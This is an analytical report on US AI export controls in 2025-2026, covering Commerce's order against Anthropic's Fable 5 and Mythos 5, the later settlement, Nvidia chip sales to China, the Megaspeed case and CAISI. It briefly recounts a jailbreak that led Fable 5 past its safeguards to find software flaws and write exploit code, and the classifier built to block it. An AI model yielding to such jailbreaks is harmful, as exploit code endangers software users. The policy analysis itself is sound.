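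An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Other accounts count the 90 minutes from the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick had signed an is-informed letter, which bound only Anthropic. It required the company to apply for a licence before sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut down both models for all its customers but kept its older models available.

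### What Amazon found and what Lutnick wrote

Prompts from Amazon's researchers had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security researchers call a method of getting past a model's safeguards a "jailbreak".

Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a provision of the 2018 export-control Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the provision. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

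| | Amazon's report | Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Danger | Someone gets past the safeguards and uses the model to find flaws in software | Military-intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries obtain the models |
| Who might do harm | Any user, American or foreign | Foreign military-intelligence users |
| Obvious remedy | Better safeguards for everyone | A licence for each foreign recipient |

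The two concerns are compatible, since a Chinese military hacker could use a jailbreak as easily as a criminal. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military-intelligence finding some basis in public facts. But Lutnick did not explain the connection, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he never identified which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

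The order was also much wider than its stated ground. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order also covered users in countries not on the list, such as Norway. The is-informed letters that Commerce has often sent to chip companies were narrower, stopping sales to particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Officials could have defended the breadth on practical grounds. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, so an order against Chinese users alone would have added little to that policy, and it would have depended on nationality checks that the company did not have.

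### Disputed facts

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI chief, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny the Chinese armed forces any capability described in Amazon's report.

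Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Digital Today, however, reported that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings before the order and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Anthropic's evidence is more detailed than anything officials made public, but Anthropic also has the most to lose.

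In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), the government-relations strategist Joseph Hoefer distinguishes two tests for restricting a model. Officials can ask whether it gives an adversary anything new, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's argument addresses only the first test. Under the second, it does not matter that other models have the same ability. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for the second test, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread. He also warns that agencies may drift towards it because it is easier to apply than the first, which requires close knowledge of every other model in the world.

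Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

The claim about China is the least certain. On 13 June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person, who could not say which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

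Later reports suggest that the "access" instead belonged to a legitimate customer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described concern about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Tom's Hardware, following Wired, named SK Telecom, which Anthropic had added to Project Glasswing in early June. Anthropic removed the company as soon as the White House asked, before anyone had threatened export controls. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million of revenue there in 2024, although its parent group has large Chinese interests. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report that officials had been considering export controls for several weeks. According to two anonymous White House officials, Anthropic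 had submitted a list of 111 partners for approval and then added 50 without promptly telling the government.

If these reports are right, the government was worried about China before Amazon called, but its concern was who received Mythos, and Anthropic had already dealt with the customer in question. That concern would not explain why officials demanded the withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes on 12 June.

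Some people doubted that security was the real reason. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, said the administration had weakened other export controls while being openly hostile to Anthropic. Sacks denied any link with the earlier dispute. The talks and the quick settlement are some evidence for his denial, since officials who wanted to punish the company would have had little reason to settle after 18 days.

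### Why the ban fell on foreigners

Officials were afraid that users could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool. They asked Anthropic by telephone to fix the safeguards or stop offering the model to anyone, which would have addressed the risk directly. BIS has no power to order this, because its licences cover exports and deemed exports, not sales to Americans at home. Lutnick therefore had to restrict who could use the model instead.

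If an American criminal and a French student on a visa, both in Cleveland, had wanted to use the jailbreak to attack a local hospital, the order by its terms would have barred Anthropic from serving only the student. It also barred a French engineer at Anthropic's own office from working on the model to repair the safeguards. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so many immigrants on Anthropic's staff could have kept working on the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 percent, but that figure includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents.

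BIS had avoided this problem in October 2022 by exempting deemed exports from the new chip requirement. In June 2026 Lutnick expressly included them. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and over time would make it harder for American laboratories to hire the people they depend on.

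In practice the order did stop the American criminal, because Anthropic's records did not let it separate users by nationality, so it closed the service to all of them. This gave officials what they had demanded that afternoon. But a company that checked passports when customers signed up could have complied with the order and kept serving Americans without fixing the flaw. Export law gave Commerce no direct way to prevent that.

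The legal case for the order also depended on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, which many lawyers doubt. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not go that far. Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless called the government's authority plausible, suggesting that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for controlled hacking tools. Officials could also argue that foreign laboratories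 can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to a vast number of questions, a technique known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that a skilled person can likewise reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet under the regulations giving that program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

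Andrew Reddie, co-author of *The LLM Mirage*, argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that Congress and officials built export controls to govern things that cross a border. A model like Fable 5 stays on servers in the United States while people all over the world use its capabilities. The Diffusion Rule's dormant control on model weights would not have helped Lutnick either, because it applied to copies of the weights.

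### How Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff and government officials spoke almost every day for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions he had listed in an annex, including government agencies. He also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

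Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. An export-control official would find this natural, because a licence depends on who receives the item and Commerce could name every recipient. A safety official might also have accepted it, since a company that defends a power grid is less likely to misuse a model than an unknown user.

The main change to Fable 5 was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic worked with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that method in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which inconveniences American and foreign customers alike.

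Researchers at CAISI assessed the safeguards, and Anthropic says they tested both the old and new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the case for the original order looks weak. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it gives no date for CAISI's judgement.

In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He also said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen "America's leadership in AI". Diversion and leadership are common terms in export control, but approving a product is normally a safety regulator's job.

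According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

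Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of promises. Government evaluators would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to those models' safeguards, and computing power for their own tests. These promises go further than the 2024 reporting proposal, which would have required no tests. But that proposal would have covered every developer above a published threshold, while the promises bound only Anthropic, which had just gone 18 days without its best products.

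Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that produces only what weaker models can already produce would score low on the first criterion, which would settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favour.

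### The argument over procedure

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those standards. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four dangers he wanted tested: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The June order dealt only with cyberattacks.

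Cybersecurity experts objected on practical grounds. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders use the same skills as attackers, but they look for software flaws in order to repair them. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The signatories know the work well, although some also relied on the models.

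In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what facts supported the finding about military intelligence, who had carried out the technical tests, and whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that Congress set for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip that procedure. Other questions covered who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria. They did not dispute that a dangerous model might need restricting.

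Kessler answered some of these points before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. His written statement, headed "the AI Arms Race and the ICTS Office", covered fines, tariffs and connected cars but did not mention Anthropic, so committee members had to raise the subject. According to S&P Global (2026), he said an is-informed letter did not need formal agreement from State, Defense and Energy. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. According to press accounts from June, the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings.

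*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across government. But he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary system of early testing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In effect, the June letter had become a threat to companies that did not cooperate with the voluntary scheme, which the President had announced ten days before the letter.

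Other critics thought the order would damage the American lead it was meant to protect. William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at Commerce, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers to find or develop alternatives, as had happened with satellites and encryption. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a free model the day after the order and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have built the model well before then, so the release is evidence that the order created a marketing opportunity, but not yet that it led to lost customers. Reinsch thought loose controls were unsafe too, because technology sold widely ends up in China and Russia, and he expected any technical fix to fail eventually.

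### The source of the order and the effect of export law

If the reports about SK Telecom are accurate, the concern about China existed before BIS became involved. But the order was probably a response to Amazon's warning about a flaw that anybody could use. Cairncross called the first meeting and Bessent argued with Amodei, so the decision came from the White House and several departments, with Kessler in a supporting role. An agency determined to hold China back would also have been adding names to its Entity List, but as of July 2026 BIS had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the think tank CSIS that S&P Global cites.

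The agency's legal tools changed what officials asked for more clearly here than in any of the earlier cases. At 1 p.m., officials wanted Anthropic to take its models down because they considered them dangerous. By 5:21 p.m., Lutnick had to require a licence for foreigners and give a reason involving Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Someone who read only the letter would think the order was about rivalry with China.

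That supports part of the argument for a tilt. The law pushed Commerce to justify the order by pointing to foreign enemies, and Commerce said nothing about American misuse because its rules gave it no reason to. But the remedy was a better safeguard for every user, tested by a safety body. Commerce used an export control to get a safety result it had no authority to demand openly, and it had no standard to apply to the next company.

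Apart from Commerce, Treasury was the agency most likely to have been able to act within days, because its sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Treasury's case would have been even weaker than Commerce's, since Congress has barred the use of those sanctions powers against "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. CAISI could test the model but could not order anyone to withdraw it. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier, but that did not stop the public from using its models.

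The government could also ask companies to restrict access. Anthropic had removed SK Telecom on request, but a request to the company on 12 June had failed. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight, so its consent is poor evidence that requests would work without a threat behind them.

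The defenders of BIS are right that it can act quickly. Lutnick could act about a day after Amazon's warning because he needed neither a public rule nor the formal agreement of other departments. Just Security argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use.

If Congress had created a safety regulator with power to suspend a model, the regulator could have ordered Anthropic to repair Fable 5 for everyone, without barring the company's French engineers or mentioning Chinese spies. It might also have had to publish a standard and hear the company's side. But it would probably have faced the same pressure from the White House that evening, and because Bessent and Cairncross were convinced that the danger was real, it might well have suspended the model too.

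## Chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the Trump administration cleared several Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that BIS had refused them by default until that January, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. A month later Commerce barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The H200 approvals, part of a longer run of decisions in which Commerce loosened its controls, are hard to explain if BIS's mission pushes American policy towards holding China back.

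### The H20 ban and its reversal

The loosening began with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within BIS's limits on sales to China. It calculates slowly, but its fast memory makes it good at inference (running trained models). In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia and other firms that they needed licences to sell such chips to China. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), officials said the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

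The control lasted about three months. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used it as a bargaining tool in trade talks in Geneva and London. After the London round, Washington said it would lift some export controls in return for China easing its own restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets.

The danger of a Chinese supercomputer was no smaller in July than in April, so officials had either accepted it in exchange for something else or never cared much about it. Export controls suit this kind of bargaining because BIS can impose and lift them quickly.

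Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a reason that had more to do with rivalry, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software built around them (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump in person with a similar argument. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he argued that the United States gains more if China depends on American-designed chips than if it goes without them.

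This argument treats AI as a contest, as the 2022 controls did, but Lutnick and Huang wanted to win by keeping China as a customer rather than by denying it compute. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term disagreed with this strategy, and told Lutnick in a letter that the H20 decision endangered America's military and economic lead in AI.

The dependence strategy works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's use of the word "addicted" angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that China cited security concerns, and that the refusal helped Huawei, which would otherwise have had to compete with the H20.

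Huang also said that the controls had not slowed China down. The usual evidence is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Phenomenal World argues that this model counts against the controls whichever chips DeepSeek used, because either the company did not need banned chips or the controls did not stop it from getting them. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. If so, that supports enforcing the controls better at least as much as it supports dropping them.

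### The H200 and the 25 percent payment

The White House responded to China's refusal by offering a better chip. According to Semafor, officials hoped the H200 was powerful enough for China to accept, although Nvidia already had a newer generation of chips called Blackwell.

President Trump made this decision himself. In November 2025 Lutnick said the President would have the final word and was hearing from "lots of different advisers", Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025) reports. On 3 December Huang met Trump and warned that restrictions would give up the Chinese market and help firms like Huawei expand abroad, according to ICAS (2025), a US-China relations think tank. Huang told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips, Fortune (2025) reports. Within days Trump agreed to H200 sales in return for a 25 percent payment to the government.

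That same week, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, were negotiating with China over how to carry out an October trade deal. The timing suggests the chips may have been part of the bargain, but nobody has shown that they were. Greer said the following May that chip controls had not come up at the leaders' meeting in Beijing, and that China would decide whether its companies bought the H200 (Bloomberg, *Greer*, 2026).

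The government collects its payment as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this roundabout method.

Members of both parties objected. At a hearing in January 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was "ceding our advantage" in the AI race, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, blamed business executives for reshaping policy to make short-term profits. Meeks and Huang disagreed about the H200, but both based their arguments on America's need to stay ahead.

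### The rule of 15 January 2026

BIS put the President's decision into a rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2026). Exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to China. For some chips, however, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and must fall below two limits:

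- a total processing performance of 21,000
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory

The rule names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The figures below follow from the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | About 3,350 | Case by case |
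| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls so close under the first limit that BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The limit is more than four times the 4,800 threshold that BIS set in October 2022, so the January rule moved back towards the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected that year. Bessent had suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in a year or two, once Nvidia had better ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*.

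An exporter who wants case-by-case review must show that:

1. sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need
2. China will receive no more than half of the computing power that American customers have bought in the form of the same chip
3. no military user, weapons programme or company on the Entity List will use the chips, even remotely
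4. the buyer checks its own customers' identities, protects its buildings, and has named any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries
5. an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment

The second condition could allow very large sales. If American customers had bought a million H200s since the chip came out, for example, China could receive up to 500,000, ten times as many chips of similar speed as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let Malaysia buy in three years. The condition also makes it pointless for Nvidia to design another chip solely for China, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero.

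The new policy covers only chips exported from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, and a direct shipment from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government can charge its tariff.

BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the data centre is in Shanghai, but applies a presumption of denial if it is in Malaysia. BIS did not give a reason for the difference.

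The rule requires laboratory tests of the chip's speed but no tests of models trained on the chip. But a cloud company that uses the chips needs permission from BIS to share weights trained on them with anyone the licence does not name, and it may not let military or blacklisted users run algorithms trained on them. BIS evidently thinks an export licence can govern what happens to a model after training. It could have required safety tests in the same way, but chose only to control who gets the model.

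BIS justified the change as necessary to maintain America's "technological superiority" and leadership in AI. It had used the same goal a year earlier to justify the much tighter limits in the Diffusion Rule. This goal keeps BIS focused on rivals, but officials can't decide from it alone whether to allow sales.

### Megaspeed

The administration's trade policy also slowed the enforcement of controls it had kept. In late 2025 BIS suspended its "affiliates rule" for a year. The rule would have extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. Lutnick told Congress that the rule was a smart idea but "part of the balance" of the trade agreement with China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. He also declined to add about 100 companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List.

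The most troublesome case was Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company. In October 2025, Republican senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate it. Cotton (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and cited a press investigation reporting that American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The Information later reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

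American investigators had opened an inquiry in 2024. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) summarises a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said that investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. But Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

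In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) blame Lutnick for the delay. Their Axios report relies on six unnamed people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. According to the report, in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, President Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, but Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted carrying it out.

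On 5 November, according to the same report, Bessent pressed Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, and the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Trade Representative took Bessent's side. The group then went to see the President. Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who favoured the controls, and told the group to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

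A Commerce spokesperson denied that any such conversation between Bessent and Lutnick had taken place, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The spokesperson did not immediately comment on the other allegations, including the claim that the President had approved curbs three times. Bessent's public complaint about Commerce two days later supports the account of a delay but not the details about Trump.

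Bessent is not a neutral witness, because he and Lutnick both wanted to be Treasury Secretary and have since clashed over trade. He also said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision to allow the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory.

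Lutnick's reported fear of a trade war is believable, even though the sources for the meeting are anonymous, because it fits his public remarks about the affiliates rule. Another dispute suggests that he also cared about American sales. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a New York Times report about a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. When officials asked Oracle to cancel, Kessler said that Lutnick objected, because cancelling would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

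The delay is more puzzling because a majority vote is enough to add a name to the Entity List, so State, Defense and the Treasury might have outvoted Commerce. Nobody has reported whether they called a vote. Winning one might not have been enough, since Commerce leads the committee and BIS issues the rule that makes a listing take effect.

The dispute became public in November, after reports that American intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang of spying for China. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations continue in both countries.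 Lutnick will testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The listing stopped one group of firms from buying chips. Eight days earlier, BIS had announced the broader remote-access rule, which is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot freely buy. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance.

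Suppose our Malaysian data-centre company had bought several thousand H200s and was renting 500 of them to one Chinese customer:

500 × 15,800 = 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold.

If the customer then asked for another 300, the total would become

800 × 15,800 = 12.6 million units,

and the Malaysian company would need a licence for the new use, even though the chips had not moved. Morrison Foerster explains that it could not avoid this by dividing the work between two sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network. Companies that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

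BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because it saw less danger to national security in them. So it can distinguish between uses of AI when it wants to. But this control does not cover customers from the United States or Japan, whatever they are training. It also covers only data centres overseas, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in Texas, as it could under the October 2022 controls. The dangers BIS listed, which included weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, all involved companies from hostile countries.

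BIS reviews these licences case by case. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These measures are much stronger than those Lutnick had reportedly wanted to take against one company in Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other departments often influence BIS's rules, but an agency seldom says that others wrote one. The statement may simply have been accurate. It came two days after Bessent's complaint, however, and may also have been Commerce's way of telling China and the chip industry whom to blame for a policy its secretary had resisted.

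On either reading, people outside BIS decided what the rule would contain, much as the White House had set the aim of the 2022 controls. But the rule relied on BIS's legal powers and takes effect through its licences. Because licences are reviewed case by case, Commerce will have much influence over how strict the rule is in practice, subject to the recommendations of State, Defense and Energy.

### The President, the secretary and the agency

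Trump's administration saw AI as a race with China both before and after it loosened the controls. Its July 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" on the cover. BIS staff do not appear to have initiated any of the loosening. Trump decided on the H200, Bessent used the H20 in trade talks, and Lutnick held back the listing of Megaspeed. Kessler reportedly told colleagues who pressed him about the company, "That's a decision for the secretary." Former Commerce officials have complained of Lutnick's "micromanaging", according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

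The people in charge seem to matter more than the agency's habits. The same department tightened the controls under Biden, and the inquiry into Megaspeed began before Trump returned to office. The New York Times reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into the company after Nvidia intervened. If that is right, investigators were acting in line with the agency's mission until their political superior overruled them.

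Lutnick was one of several people in the Situation Room, but his objection counted for more because his department issues the listings. That is evidence that the choice of agency matters. In this case, the choice helped the side that wanted to sell to China, the opposite of what critics of BIS predict.

Selling more chips to China did not improve safety. It gave Chinese developers more compute for training powerful models without requiring anyone to test those models. Lutnick and Huang defended the sales by talking about market share and dependence. They could have argued that trade calms the race and gives developers on both sides more time to be careful, but they did not. The restrictions of November 2026 did not require any safety tests either.

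The legal tools had little effect on the policy's aim, but they made that aim easier to bargain over. BIS could impose the H20 licence requirement in April, and the administration could offer to lift it in July, without consulting the public or Congress. If BIS ever attached safety tests to its export licences, a President could trade those away too. A law requiring American laboratories to test their models would be harder to give up in talks with China, because Congress would have to repeal it.

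The chip sales of 2025 and 2026 give better evidence than the earlier cases of whether another body would have acted differently, because the departments disagreed. State or Defense would probably have listed Megaspeed months sooner. This doesn't show that departments responsible for trade are always softer on China, since the US Trade Representative also wanted the listing. Bessent pushed for it too in 2026, though he had defended the H20 reversal in 2025. On the H200, any department would have had to persuade Trump or carry out his decision.

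## Frontier-AI oversight housed in other bodies

The departments that argued over Megaspeed all answered to one President and relied on the same export licences. Several other bodies oversee frontier AI without licensing exports. In Washington, an institute at NIST has tested models since 2024, and in June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a similar task. The European Union, California and New York have their own oversight arrangements. If these bodies also turned towards rivalry with China, placing compute governance in BIS explains less of that turn than critics of the placement think.

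### The institute at NIST

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, days after Biden's executive order on AI. Its early work concerned what models could do, regardless of who used them. In 2024 NIST published the institute's draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. The institute and its British counterpart also tested two American models before release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

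The institute had national-security duties even then. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum that made it the government's main contact for companies volunteering their models for testing. That November it set up a taskforce, TRAINS, with experts from the Defense and Energy departments and other agencies. Including them made sense because a standards agency cannot easily judge on its own whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

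On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave CAISI six duties, three of which concern foreign countries. It must compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries" and track "the state of international AI competition". It must look for back doors and malign influence in adversaries' systems. It must also resist burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

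The other duties cover guidelines for industry, voluntary testing for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and joint work with defence and intelligence agencies. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name, and Lutnick did not mention AI systems that evade human control, which Biden's order had listed as a danger. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the name the centre took in autumn 2026, still lists these duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

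Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 change mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. FedScoop thought the centre's main role was largely the same, since it would still evaluate models and deal with industry. Both are partly right, because the centre kept its old methods but Lutnick gave it new subjects to work on.

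### Testing Chinese models

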